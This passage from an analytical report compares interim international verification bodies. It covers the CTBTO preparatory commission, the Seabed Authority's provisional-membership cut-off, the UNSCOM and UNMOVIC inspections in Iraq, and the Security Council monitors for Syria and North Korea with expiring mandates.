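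Civil uses matter more for how long the commission lasts. A government that cares little about test bans may still want tsunami warnings, and its support makes the commission harder to close. Some supporters of the treaty have made this argument openly. At a Washington meeting in September 2011, the legal scholar David Koplow presented four legal options for securing the system's benefits without entry into force. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Language Matters* (2011) reports that the favourite was to stop calling the commission "preparatory" and its secretariat "provisional". This has largely happened in everyday use. In its factsheet, the commission calls itself the CTBTO, the name of the permanent organisation that does not yet exist, and gives "Preparatory Commission" as its formal title.

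There is a stronger case for drift in the commission's campaigning for the treaty. Under paragraph 18, the commission is to "follow the ratification process" and give legal and technical advice to signatories that ask for it. The 2026 factsheet lists "promoting universal support of the Treaty" as the first of the commission's two main tasks. The secretariat says it has approached virtually all states since September 2023, with special attention to the 44 and to countries that host stations. It also sends missions to capitals, runs workshops for diplomats and maintains a youth group. Floyd led a mission to Tonga in May 2025, and Tonga signed and ratified in July 2026, though this sequence does not prove that the visit was the reason.

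Advising states on request is a smaller job than persuading them to join. The members have known about the campaigning for years and fund it, partly through the budget and to a significant extent through voluntary contributions. That amounts to consent, but they gave it one programme at a time and have never changed the wording of paragraph 18.

Maintenance raises the same question and costs much more. Mayhew and Höfter describe a dispute among signatories over what provisional operation means. Some argue that until entry into force the stations exist only to prove that they work, so the commission should not maintain them fully. Others reply that neglecting the stations would make the eventual start far more expensive, and that the network already provides valuable data. The dispute has become urgent because some older stations now have obsolete equipment. The working group on verification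 is identifying the network's technical needs for 2026 to 2048.

A 22-year maintenance plan is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "interim". But both sides have a reasonable reading of "as necessary", because the drafters did not say what the operation had to be necessary for. If the purpose is to test the equipment, the commission could run stations for a while and then put them on reduced service, but being ready on an unknown date requires running them continuously. A clause that named one of these purposes, or required a new decision after a set number of years of provisional operation, would have made the members choose.

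### A success in all but law, or a substitute for the treaty

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, credits the treaty with near-universal support and a global norm against testing, backed by a robust technical organisation (*The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, 2025). Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature, and have declared about ten since. Floyd's explanation is that governments know they cannot hide a test, as reported in 24sata's *Rusija napustila UN-ovu nuklearnu agenciju, nastavlja suradnju* (2024).

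The timing fits only part of this argument. The five official nuclear powers stopped testing by the mid-1990s, and the commission began building its network in 1997, so the network cannot have caused them to stop. It may have helped keep them from resuming by making each more confident that any sizeable test by the others would be detected. North Korea tested six times even though the network was sure to detect it. The record therefore supports the modest claim that the commission has made large tests impossible to conceal and has given states that want to keep the moratorium better grounds for doing so.

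The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, remarks that after nearly three decades one could easily mistake the "interim" commission for a permanent body, and objects to the United States paying $29 million a year towards it. Some of the treaty's supporters worried that dropping "preparatory" from the commission's name would look like accepting that the treaty might never enter into force. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, defended the idea in 2011. He conceded that such steps were a poor substitute for entry into force, but pointed out that their critics could not persuade the Senate or the holdout governments.

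The second worry implies that a good interim body could ease the pressure to ratify, and the commission's rules make this possible. Any signatory can vote and receive the network's data without ratifying, and it need not accept inspectors on its territory until the treaty enters into force. The United States, for example, has not ratified, but it holds a seat on the commission and has donated analysis software to the data centre.

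Even so, the interim body probably explains little of the delay. Russia said it withdrew its ratification for parity with the United States, and India had refused to sign before the commission existed. Thirty-five of the 44 states ratified and have kept their ratifications, although they too could have had the data without ratifying. The 44-state rule also means the test-ban treaty has no fixed date like the one that may have hurried the US Senate over the chemical weapons treaty, and this would be so even if the commission did not exist.

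Individual members have more influence through their funding than through the end clause. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States lost its vote in May 2007 after running up $38 million in arrears since 2002, and the commission warned that it could not finish the network without the payments. The penalty is mild because the commission normally decides by consensus, but the loss of nearly a quarter of the budget is serious for the other members.

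Late and partial payment remains a problem. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) listed 104 states that had paid their 2025 dues in full by the end of that year, including Russia but not the United States. As of 23 August 2026, the list for 2026 had 95 states and included neither the United States nor Russia. China had paid only part of its dues. A large contributor can shrink an interim body by paying late, without having to win a vote on closing it.

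The moratorium also came under strain in autumn 2025, when Trump said he had instructed the Pentagon to resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries and accused Russia and China of testing in secret. Both countries denied the accusation. On 10 November the US representative, Howard Solomon, defended the policy at a meeting of the commission, according to The Independent's *US official defends Trump’s nuclear test comments by citing mounting risks*. Russia's envoy complained afterwards that the United States had again failed to explain its position and had talked about technical and financial matters, TASS's *US fails to clarify its position on nuclear tests* reported. Russia has said it would test only if the United States did so first.

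The last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* describes the testing moratorium as the one meaningful restraint that continues. Floyd warned in April that a test by any country would lead others to follow, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). He wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify the test-ban treaty together. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, gave a similar warning about reciprocal tests at the end of August, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

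The American accusations appear to concern a kind of test that the commission cannot check. Experts told the Associated Press that the network cannot detect very small explosions inside metal chambers underground. The treaty provides for such suspicions to be addressed through consultation between governments, confidence-building measures and, as a last resort, on-site inspection. The US State Department has raised concerns about China's Lop Nur site and Russia's Novaya Zemlya. Russian experts took part in the Namibian exercise in November 2026, but no team can inspect either site until China, Russia, the United States and the six other states whose ratification is still required have ratified.

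## Provisional membership of the Seabed Authority: a cut-off date that held

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, at first allowed states that had not ratified its treaty to be members, but only until a fixed date. On 16 November 1998, eight such states, including the United States, lost their membership, and the Authority continued without them. By contrast, a state that signs the test-ban treaty keeps full membership of the treaty's commission even if it never ratifies.

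The Authority is a permanent regulator. It monitors whether mining contractors keep to their exploration plans, but verification is not its main role. The only feature that carries over to interim verification bodies is the time limit on the benefits states may enjoy without ratifying.

### From the 1982 convention to the 1994 Agreement

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the minerals of the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind and provides for an Authority to control mining. From 1983 to 1994 a preparatory commission prepared for the Authority and for a tribunal to settle law of the sea disputes. The commission drafted rules and registered seven "pioneer investors", including groups from India, France, Japan, China and the Soviet Union. Each investor had to report on its work, train people the commission chose and give up part of its area in stages. The commission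 then certified whether the investor had met its obligations.

The resolution that governed these investors' rights ceased to have effect when the convention entered into force on 16 November 1994. The International Seabed Authority (1998) acknowledged that their legal position would remain unclear until it issued them contracts, which required a mining code. According to Ayali's *New Rules For Undersea Mining* (2000), the Authority issued that code only in the summer of 2000. An interim regime that ends when its treaty enters into force can leave a gap of several years if the permanent rules are not ready.

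The United States had stayed outside the convention. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), it objected that the mining terms would deter investment, conflicted with free-market principles and did not assure access to seabed minerals. Many other industrial states had also stayed out. To bring these countries in, governments negotiated the new terms in the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994). Australia's representative told the UN General Assembly (1994) that the Agreement would create the conditions for universal participation.

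The new terms released states from paying for a mine run by the Authority's own planned company, and replaced the convention's rules on handing over mining technology with purchases on the open market. They also let small groups of states block decisions in the Authority's 36-member Council, and reserved a Council seat for the world's largest economy if it joined. The negotiators dropped the convention's compulsory review conference as well. Instead, the Assembly of all members may review the system at any time if the Council recommends it.

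### The time limits, clause by clause

The Agreement could not enter into force until 40 states had consented to it. At least seven had to come from a list of states with an early stake in seabed mining, and five of those seven had to be developed countries. The convention was due to enter into force within four months, probably long before the Agreement met these conditions. Article 7 of the Agreement therefore provided for provisional application, under which states follow a treaty before it binds them.

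Provisional application of the Agreement began on 16 November 1994. It covered states that had supported the Agreement's adoption in the General Assembly, unless they opted out in writing, and states that signed, acceded or gave notice. It was to end when the Agreement entered into force, or on 16 November 1998 if too few states on the mining list had consented by then. A shortage of other ratifications would not have ended it on that date.

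The Netherlands ratified the Agreement on 28 June 1996, the day the conditions for its entry into force were met, and it entered into force a month later. Provisional application then ended for everyone. Without a further rule, states that had not ratified would have immediately lost their membership of the Authority.

Paragraph 12 in the first section of the Annex limited how long a state could remain a provisional member. Because the Agreement entered into force before 16 November 1996, a state that had been applying it provisionally could remain a "member on a provisional basis" until that date by notifying the UN Secretary-General. To stay longer, it had to ask the Council, which could grant one or more extensions totalling no more than two years if satisfied that the state "has been making efforts in good faith to become a party". Provisional membership could therefore last until 16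 November 1998 at the latest.

If the Agreement had entered into force later, the Council would have had to grant membership to any state that passed the same test, but the last date would still have been 16 November 1998. The drafters set a calendar date instead of a period counted from entry into force, so slow ratification could shorten provisional membership but not prolong it.

Provisional members had the same rights and duties as other members. They could sponsor a mining group's application to explore, but the contract would end if the sponsor's membership lapsed before it ratified. A provisional member that failed to pay its contributions was to lose its membership. This rule had little effect at first, because the UN's regular budget paid for the Authority until the end of 1997.

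### How the Council applied the good-faith test

Before the first cut-off, the Council asked states requesting an extension to include information about their efforts to join. It also decided that a state that requested an extension before the next session would count as a member until that session ended, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Statement by the Acting President of the Council Concerning Provisional Membership* (1996). The next session was in March 1997, so a request alone could extend a state's membership four months past the cut-off.

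Nineteen of the requests appear in two International Seabed Authority papers, both titled *Requests for Extension of Provisional Membership* (1996 and 1997). Switzerland gave a timetable for parliamentary approval, and Russia reported that its parliament was considering a draft law. The United States promised to "continue to make good-faith efforts" but did not describe them. Eight of the requests, including those from Bangladesh, Chile and Qatar, did not mention any effort or intention to ratify.

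The Council granted extensions to all nineteen applicants and to South Africa, making twenty members in all. It granted the first five extensions in August 1996 (International Seabed Authority, 1996) and sixteen more in March 1997 (International Seabed Authority, 1997); Poland was in both groups. Qatar and the Solomon Islands had applied three months after the first cut-off, and the Council backdated their extensions. In March 1998 it also backdated a second year for Canada and Ukraine, whose first extensions had run out the previous November (International Seabed Authority, 1998).

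The Council could learn little from a state's written request about whether the state would join. Of the eight states that mentioned no effort or intention to join, four joined before the final date, compared with seven of the other eleven. The Agreement did not define "efforts in good faith" or require evidence of them, and provisional members could themselves sit on the Council that judged the requests.

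The rule on unpaid contributions was enforced just as loosely. By late August 1998, nine of the eleven remaining provisional members had paid nothing towards that year's budget, according to the United Nations' *International Seabed Authority, in Two-Week Session, Makes Progress* (1998). The United States alone owed almost $1.2 million. Yet four states kept their membership until the final date and still had not paid their 1998 contributions in full by July 1999.

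### What happened on 16 November 1998

By then the Council could not extend the memberships any further. That would have required the parties to amend the Agreement, and they did not. Three states acted in the last two weeks, and the remaining eight ceased to be members. The table groups the twenty extended members by the dates in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, the official list of participants.

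| When the state consented to the Agreement | States |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Chile, Mozambique, Russia, Solomon Islands, South Africa, United Kingdom |
| March to June 1998 | European Community, Gabon, Laos |
| 2 to 13 November 1998 | Belgium, Nepal, Poland |
| After losing membership | Ukraine (1999), Bangladesh (2001), Qatar (2002), Canada (2003), Belarus (2006), Switzerland (2009) |
| No date listed | United Arab Emirates, United States |

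Belgium and Poland consented to the Agreement three days before the cut-off. It took effect for them 30 days later, after the cut-off had passed, but the International Seabed Authority (1999) did not count either among the states that lost their membership.

The United States lost its Council seat before its term began. In March 1998 the Assembly had elected it and Canada to four-year terms starting in January 1999. Italy and Australia took the two seats that August, and Italy was to step aside if the United States joined (United Nations, 1999). American diplomats could still attend and speak as observers, but not vote. At the same session they questioned a clause in the Authority's agreement with Jamaica, its host country (International Seabed Authority, *Statement of the President on the Work of the Assembly*, 1999).

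The United States lost its vote when the Council was halfway through writing its first mining code, which made the loss more serious. It also lost the right to sponsor exploration, although none of the seven registered investors was American. But it no longer owed a quarter of the Authority's budget.

Some Americans think the United States lost very little when its provisional membership ended. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* argues that deep-sea mining is a freedom of the high seas, open to every nation whether or not it has joined a treaty. The convention's parties have agreed to organise such mining through the Authority, so they might not recognise the claim of a company that relied on this argument. But a government that accepts the argument has little reason to fear losing its membership.

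### Did the dates or the new terms bring ratifications?

The new terms probably explain why most industrial states joined at all, since a deadline for leaving the Authority is unlikely to have persuaded them to accept mining rules they had refused for twelve years. Germany consented in October 1994, before provisional application had begun. Italy followed in January 1995, France in April 1996 and Japan in June 1996, although all three could have sought provisional membership until late 1998. The first cut-off may still have hurried some governments, since ten states consented in June 1996 alone.

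The final date seems to have affected when some states ratified. Three of the last eleven provisional members consented in the fortnight before the cut-off, and the terms cannot explain that timing because they had not changed since 1994. Poland had told the Authority in August that its ratification was nearly complete, which suggests that the date brought forward or secured decisions that were already close. No state joined in the eight months after the cut-off, and Switzerland, which in 1996 had said it intended to ratify "soon", did not do so until 2009.

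Another group of states faced no deadline. In July 1999, 36 members of the Authority had ratified the 1982 convention before the Agreement existed and had not yet accepted the Agreement. They remained full members because membership depended on the convention. According to the UN's list, only 19 of them have since accepted the Agreement, the first in June 2000. Of the 20 members with extensions, 18 eventually joined, 12 of them before the cut-off. The comparison is rough, since the 36 states already had their seats and many had less interest in the new mining terms. But it fits the view that a deadline helps when a government is willing but slow.

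Neither the Agreement's terms nor the cut-off date was enough to get the United States to ratify. The Clinton administration held that the Agreement had corrected the faults the United States had objected to, and in August 1998 its representative told the Authority that the country remained committed to the convention, but the Senate had not acted. The cut-off took seats and votes away from diplomats who already wanted to ratify, while the senators who had to approve the treaty lost nothing they had shown any sign of valuing.

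### Limiting the holdouts' benefits instead of the body's life

An expiry date on the Authority itself would have penalized every member because a few were slow to ratify. The cut-off in paragraph 12 mainly affected the states that had not ratified, and none of them could block it. It also held because it required no decision. The Council was lenient every time it had discretion, and members had little to gain from telling the United States or Canada that its efforts were not in good faith.

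The cut-off did have drawbacks for the remaining members. The eleven provisional members of August 1998 accounted for nearly a third of that year's assessed contributions. With that money in doubt, and much of it already unpaid, the Authority replaced its two sessions in 1999 with a single shorter one and left three of its 36 posts unfilled. Its finances then became more reliable. By mid-August 1999 members had paid 88 per cent of the year's budget, compared with 61 per cent at the end of August 1998. The unpaid American share was roughly equal to most of that difference.

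The cut-off did not limit how long the Authority would last or how large it could grow. The Agreement restrained the Authority separately, by requiring it to set up its organs only as they were needed and giving it a list of tasks to concentrate on until it approved the first plan for commercial mining. These tasks included processing exploration plans, writing rules and studying the environment. An interim verification body with the same kind of membership cut-off would therefore still need a separate end clause or mandate limit.

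It would also need to be able to work without the states it might lose. The Authority could do so because the convention was already in force and 130 parties remained, including most of the countries then exploring the seabed. A verification body that depends on a holdout for monitoring sites, data or inspection access would damage its own work by ending that state's membership. Founders could instead withdraw benefits the body can spare, such as votes, senior posts or early access to its data, and keep the holdout's monitoring stations connected.

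## The UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, 1991–2007: frequent reviews and no agreed test of completion

The Seabed Authority's cut-off took effect because it required no vote. In 1991, the UN Security Council made the opposite arrangement for weapons inspections in Iraq, which would continue until the Council agreed to end them. The first inspection body had deadlines of a few months for its main tasks. The Council ended the successor body's mandate in June 2007, more than four years after its last inspection.

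Unlike the preparatory commissions, these bodies checked obligations that already bound a state. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, a US-led coalition drove it out, and the Council made disarmament a condition of the cease-fire.

### Deadlines for the tasks, none for the Commission

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687*, adopted on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and any material usable in nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took charge of the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), took charge of the rest. The Secretary-General set up UNSCOM that month with 21 members, according to a 1991 account on vLex, a legal database.

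| Step | When it fell due |
|---|---|
| Iraq declares its weapons, materials and sites | 15 days after adoption |
| Secretary-General submits a plan for inspection and disarmament | 45 days after adoption |
| Special Commission forms, inspects and takes possession of banned items | 45 days after the Council approves the plan |
| Secretary-General and IAEA submit plans for long-term monitoring | 120 days after adoption |
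| Council reviews the limits on supplies to Iraq | Every 60 days |
| Council reviews the ban on Iraqi exports and the arms embargo | After 120 days, then regularly |

If the Council had approved the disarmament plan on its due date, Iraq would have had to hand everything over by early July 1991. But the resolution gave the Special Commission no expiry date, and the scheduled reviews covered the sanctions, not the Commission.

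The Council did recognize this difficulty for the observer unit that Resolution 687 also created on the border between Iraq and Kuwait. Six days later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 689* (1991) noted that only a further Council decision could end that unit, and "therefore" committed the Council to review every six months whether it should continue. Resolution 687 contains no such commitment for the weapons inspectors.

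### What "completed" meant

Iraq's strongest reason to cooperate was paragraph 22, under which the ban on buying Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation scheme and agreed that Iraq had "completed all actions contemplated" in six earlier paragraphs. Any permanent member could block that agreement, which gave the United States the "reverse veto" described earlier. A 60-day cycle put more than seventy review dates between April 1991 and March 2003, and the sanctions stayed in place whenever a review ended in disagreement.

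The word "completed" also gave the members very little to agree on. Two of the six paragraphs contain promises never to acquire banned weapons again, which have no completion date. The others cover "all" stocks, components and research facilities. Inspectors can count what a country hands over, but to confirm that it has handed over everything, they also need to know how much it had at the start. For that, they depended heavily on Iraq's own declarations.

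Iraq gave good reason for doubt. It hid its production of biological weapons until 1995, and documents that inspectors obtained from a site called the Chicken Farm showed that it had concealed large parts of its chemical programme. Yet by then Iraq had probably completed much of the disarmament that Resolution 687 demanded. The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of 1,400 experts formed after the 2003 invasion, judged that Iraq had destroyed most of its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and most of its undeclared biological ones in 1991 and 1992. Because Iraq had not declared these weapons, inspectors had no reliable way to confirm that they were gone.

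Some doubt would have remained even if Iraq's government had been honest. Demetrius Perricos, the last head of the inspectors, spoke of an "unavoidable residue of uncertainty" at the UN Security Council's *5710th meeting* (2007). A usable test would have had to specify how much uncertainty the Council would accept. In 2007, the inspectors still could not account for 326 engines from a type of anti-aircraft missile, and the Council had never decided whether a gap of that size mattered.

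There was still a case for leaving the Special Commission's mandate open-ended. If the mandate had needed a new vote after two years, Iraq could have waited for that date, and one friendly permanent member could have vetoed its renewal in 1993, two years before Iraq's biological weapons programme became known. But the open-ended mandate also meant that Iraq could not know what would satisfy the Council, so it had less reason to cooperate.

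### Resolution 1284: a smaller test

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and Iraq did not agree to their return until September 2002, according to the Arms Control Association. On 17 December 1999, the Council adopted Resolution 1284, which replaced the Special Commission with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC took over the Special Commission's assets, debts and archives. Eleven members voted for the resolution and none against, while China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained, as the United Nations reported that day.

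The resolution contained several measures meant to fix paragraph 22, including a requirement that UNMOVIC submit a work programme for the Council's approval. Under Resolution 687 the inspectors could add sites themselves, and each discovery raised further questions, so the list of open issues could grow indefinitely. An approved programme would have given Iraq and the Council the same list to work from.

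That programme was to list the "key remaining disarmament tasks", which implied that some gaps mattered more than others. If the Council had agreed on a short list, Iraq could have made progress towards sanctions relief without first accounting for every component it had owned.

The 120-day periods in Resolution 1284 offered Iraq a reward short of full disarmament, which had been missing before. According to the Acronym Institute's summary, Iraq would have to cooperate for 120 days and fulfil the key tasks once the reinforced monitoring system was fully working. The Council could then suspend sanctions for renewable periods of 120 days. Under Resolution 687, sanctions continued unless Council members agreed to lift them, whereas a suspension under Resolution 1284 would lapse unless they agreed to renew it. This automatic lapse probably made relief easier for Washington and London to consider,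 because they would not need Russian, French or Chinese votes to bring the sanctions back.

None of this limited how long UNMOVIC would last, and the new test was still incomplete. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* pointed out that the Council had left two decisive phrases, "key remaining disarmament tasks" and "cooperated in all respects", for future discussion. Three of the permanent members that would have to agree on what they meant had not supported the resolution.

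The Council never applied the test. UNMOVIC spent almost three years training and planning before its first inspection on 27 November 2002. By the time its inspectors left on 17 March 2003, just before the invasion, they had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which the UN had not inspected before. They found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes, but they found a small number of undeclared empty chemical warheads and oversaw the destruction of two-thirds of a class of missiles that exceeded the range limit.

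The inspections lasted about 110 days, so Iraq could not have completed a 120-day period of cooperation even if the period had begun on the first day. UNMOVIC presented its list of key remaining tasks on 19 March, two days after the inspectors left. The IAEA maintained that a few more months, with better Iraqi cooperation, would have been enough for a thorough assessment of Iraq's nuclear capabilities. The trial was too short to tell whether Resolution 1284 would have worked with more time, though the two undefined phrases suggest that the members would have argued over the result.

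### Four years without access

In Resolution 1483 of May 2003, the Council lifted the trade sanctions without finding that Iraq had disarmed. It also reaffirmed Iraq's disarmament obligations and said it intended to revisit the inspectors' mandates, but set no date. The United States and Britain, now occupying the country, committed to completing the disarmament themselves.

The members then disagreed about how to close UNMOVIC, according to *Update Report No. 10* from the research organisation Security Council Report. Some wanted to keep international oversight until Iraq had a legitimate government that could offer guarantees. The United States and Britain wanted the closing resolution to mention the Duelfer report, the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 findings. Russia objected that UNMOVIC had not seen the evidence behind it, and wanted UNMOVIC to write its own final report. Members also disagreed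 about whether to preserve the inspectors' expertise. While they argued, UNMOVIC continued by default, "without any substantial functions".

UNMOVIC's professional staff at headquarters fell slowly, from 51 in early 2004 (UN News, *Iraq*) to 47 (The Washington Times, 2005) and then 34 in February 2007 (UNMOVIC, *Twenty-eighth quarterly report*, 2007). At that point, two local employees in Baghdad maintained the office equipment and a mobile laboratory, and the field office in Cyprus had given up half its space.

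UNMOVIC kept reporting to the Council every three months, and its analysts watched Iraq through commercial satellite images. The Muthanna site, once Iraq's main chemical weapons factory, illustrates how poorly these images substituted for visits. As of May 2004, the analysts had seen no changes around two sealed bunkers there (United Nations, 2004). The Iraq Survey Group, whose experts could visit, reported that intruders had breached all the sealed structures on the site and removed equipment. The break-in may have happened after the May images or left no mark visible from above. By 2007 UNMOVIC had also lost track of most of more than 7,900 pieces of equipment with both civilian and military uses.

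UNMOVIC did more useful work on its methods. The February 2007 report describes a new approach to missile inspections, based on "critical points" that a country building missiles cannot easily avoid. A solid-fuel rocket, for example, requires a special mixer for the propellant and a chamber for filling the rocket case, and countries usually have very few of either. Test stands for rocket engines are another critical point. Inspectors could concentrate their cameras and sensors on these places instead of tracking every part of every missile, which would require fewer people and be less intrusive. UNMOVIC taught the approach to the experts on its roster but had no opportunity to try it in Iraq.

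### Who paid

Most estimates of the annual cost after 2003 run from $10 million to $12 million. The Iraqi government gave the higher figure in a March 2005 complaint, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. The lower figure comes from Kulish (2007), *UN Weapons Inspection Team for Iraq, UNMOVIC*. The Washington Times put the cost at about $1 million, which is hard to believe for 47 professional staff and contradicts the newspaper's own estimate that the roughly $145 million left in the account would last another decade. At $10 million to $12 million a year, the total cost from the inspectors' departure to the closing vote was between $43 million and $51 million.

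The money came from Iraqi oil revenue in an account that the UN controlled. The unspent balance was a larger burden on Iraq than the running costs. It had grown to more than $345 million by 2005, and the UN returned $200 million of it to a development fund for Iraq that June.

This arrangement removed a restraint on most interim bodies. A member of the test-ban commission that thinks the commission is too large can at least refuse to pay. The Council's members bore almost none of UNMOVIC's costs, so delay in ending its mandate cost them very little. Iraq, which did pay, was not on the Council. It asked in March 2005, November 2006 and April 2007 for the mandate to end.

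The staff do not seem to have been the obstacle. In June 2003 the Secretary-General asked Perricos to take the job for six months, and he stayed for four years. He repeatedly asked the Council to revisit the mandate and decide what would close the file, though he told Kulish that Iraq should first sign the latest arms control agreements.

### Resolution 1762

The Council ended the mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA's Iraq office on 29 June 2007. Fourteen members voted for Resolution 1762 and Russia abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007).

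The members recognised that inspections were "no longer necessary" to verify compliance, but did not agree that Iraq had completed its disarmament. In a letter attached to the resolution, the United States and Britain said they had taken all appropriate steps to eliminate Iraq's "known" weapons. France accepted that a low level of uncertainty remained but held that it no longer justified such exceptional monitoring. Britain said that the Council was changing its approach and not closing the file.

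Russia objected that UNMOVIC had never certified the result. According to an American diplomatic cable published as Scoop's *Cablegate*, Russia had asked the resolution's sponsors for the parts of the Duelfer report relevant to certification, including classified material, and had not received them. VOA reported that Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said the age of the dispute and some concessions had allowed Russia "not to block this resolution". A Russian veto would have kept UNMOVIC open, although it had not inspected anything for four years.

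Shutting the office took another eight months, and the UN kept $12 million to do it. The hardest part was the archives, which held about 460 metres of paper and a terabyte of electronic records, including recipes for nerve agents and blueprints for missiles. The Council restricted confidential files for 30 years and the most sensitive ones for 60, with a committee of three UN officials to consider earlier access. Two days before the vote, UNMOVIC had published an edited history of Iraq's weapons programmes with lessons from the inspections. Kulish had reported that it would run to 1,200 pages.

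### Waste, or a reserve that nobody adopted

These four years can easily be seen as a waste. UNMOVIC could not do the job in its mandate, the Iraq Survey Group was doing much of it, and Iraq, while recovering from war, was paying for the staff and bearing the effects of the delay. Britain told the Council in 2007 that for some time neither UNMOVIC nor the IAEA's Iraq office had been able to carry out its functions usefully.

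Others thought the world would need UNMOVIC again. By 2007 it had a roster of 380 trained experts and had run 39 courses for them, many with host governments' help. It knew how to organise surprise inspections of several kinds of weapon at once. The OPCW and the IAEA could carry on the chemical and nuclear work, but no permanent organisation inspected missiles or biological weapons. RFE/RL reported that in 2004 experts at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, recommended that governments seriously consider a permanent body of this type, especially for biological weapons. A smaller proposal was to keep only the roster.

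The argument for waiting was reasonable at first, because until early 2005 the Iraq Survey Group was still at work and Iraq had no elected government that could take over the obligations. After that, the mandate served little purpose in Iraq. The remaining reason to keep it was that the inspectors' expertise could be useful elsewhere, and it was hard to justify charging Iraq for that.

The reserve of experts was also shrinking. UNMOVIC's advisory commissioners had warned in early 2004 that experts, "once dispersed, were difficult to reassemble at short notice", and three years later a third of the professional posts filled at that time were vacant or no longer existed. An expiry date, which the Council has attached to several later monitoring bodies, would have forced an earlier decision about Iraq, but it would not have given the experts other work. The Council needed to decide separately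 whether to keep the roster and the training, who would pay for them, and which countries the inspectors could be sent to.

It never made that decision. UNMOVIC's commissioners discussed the subject in February 2007 and expressed "a spectrum of views". Resolution 1762 encouraged member states to maintain similar expertise but made no organisation responsible for it. In June 2008 the Secretary-General again suggested that the world would benefit from practical ways to preserve what the inspectors had learned. The inspectors' contracts had ended that February, and only three support staff had stayed on for a few months to deal with the remaining work.

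## Security Council mandates with expiry dates: Syria, North Korea and Iran

The Security Council had to vote to close its inspection body for Iraq, and took four years to do so. But it approved monitors for Syria and North Korea for about a year at a time, so their work would end unless the Council voted to renew it. Russia ended the Syrian body in November 2017 and the North Korean one in April 2024 by vetoing their renewal, although at least eleven of the fifteen members voted each time to continue. The Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme had a ten-year limit, and governments disagree about whether it expired at the end of that period.

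### How a fixed term creates a veto

Each permanent member can use its veto to secure the default outcome of any Council measure, which is what happens if the Council adopts no new resolution. The defaults for Syria, North Korea and Iran were as follows.

| Measure | If the Council adopts nothing | How one permanent member can secure that result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators of chemical attacks in Syria | They close when their term ends | Veto the renewal |
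| Experts monitoring the sanctions on North Korea | They close when their term ends | Veto the renewal |
| The sanctions on North Korea | They continue | Veto the repeal |
| Resolution 2231 on Iran | It ends on 18 October 2025 | Veto an extension |
| Iran's relief from earlier sanctions, after a party to the nuclear deal reports a serious breach | It ends after 30 days | Veto a resolution that continues the relief |

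A state with this power can also use it to bargain. As the end of a term approaches, it can ask for changes to the body's methods or reports, or to something larger, and the other members know that they may lose the whole body if they refuse. A state that objects to a body with no end date has much less leverage.

### The Joint Investigative Mechanism in Syria

By 2015 an OPCW fact-finding mission had concluded that someone was using chlorine as a weapon in Syria's civil war, but its mandate did not allow it to establish who. On 7 August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible "to the greatest extent feasible", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015), Establishing Mechanism to Identify Perpetrators* (2015). The Council of the EU, in a decision supporting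 the Mechanism, gave its term as one year, extendable if the Security Council thought it necessary. The resolution required the fact-finders to share all their evidence with the Mechanism, including medical records and interview tapes.

By the autumn of 2016 the Mechanism had blamed the Syrian armed forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one sulphur mustard attack. The Council then voted unanimously to extend the mandate by just under three weeks (UN News, *Security Council extends mandate of UN-OPCW body on chemical weapons use*, 2016). In mid-November it renewed the mandate for another year, again unanimously, so Russia voted for both extensions even though the Mechanism had already found against its ally Syria.

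The next renewal coincided with a much more damaging case, a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The Mechanism was due to report on the attack on 26 October, and the United States put a one-year renewal to the vote on 24 October. Russia wanted to see the report first. After a motion to adjourn failed, it vetoed the draft, which had eleven votes in favour, according to the United Nations. Two days later the Mechanism reported that it was confident the Syrian government was responsible for the sarin.

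Russia and China had submitted a draft of their own, which Bolivia endorsed at the start of the meeting recorded in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2017). Russia withdrew the text before the vote and Bolivia put it forward instead, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*. Both that text and a second American draft failed on 16 November (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*). Japan tried again to extend the mandate the next day, hours before it ran out.

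| Date in 2017 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | One-year renewal, United States | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | One-year renewal, United States | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | One-year renewal, Bolivia | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 17 November | 30-day extension, Japan | 12 | 2 | 1 |

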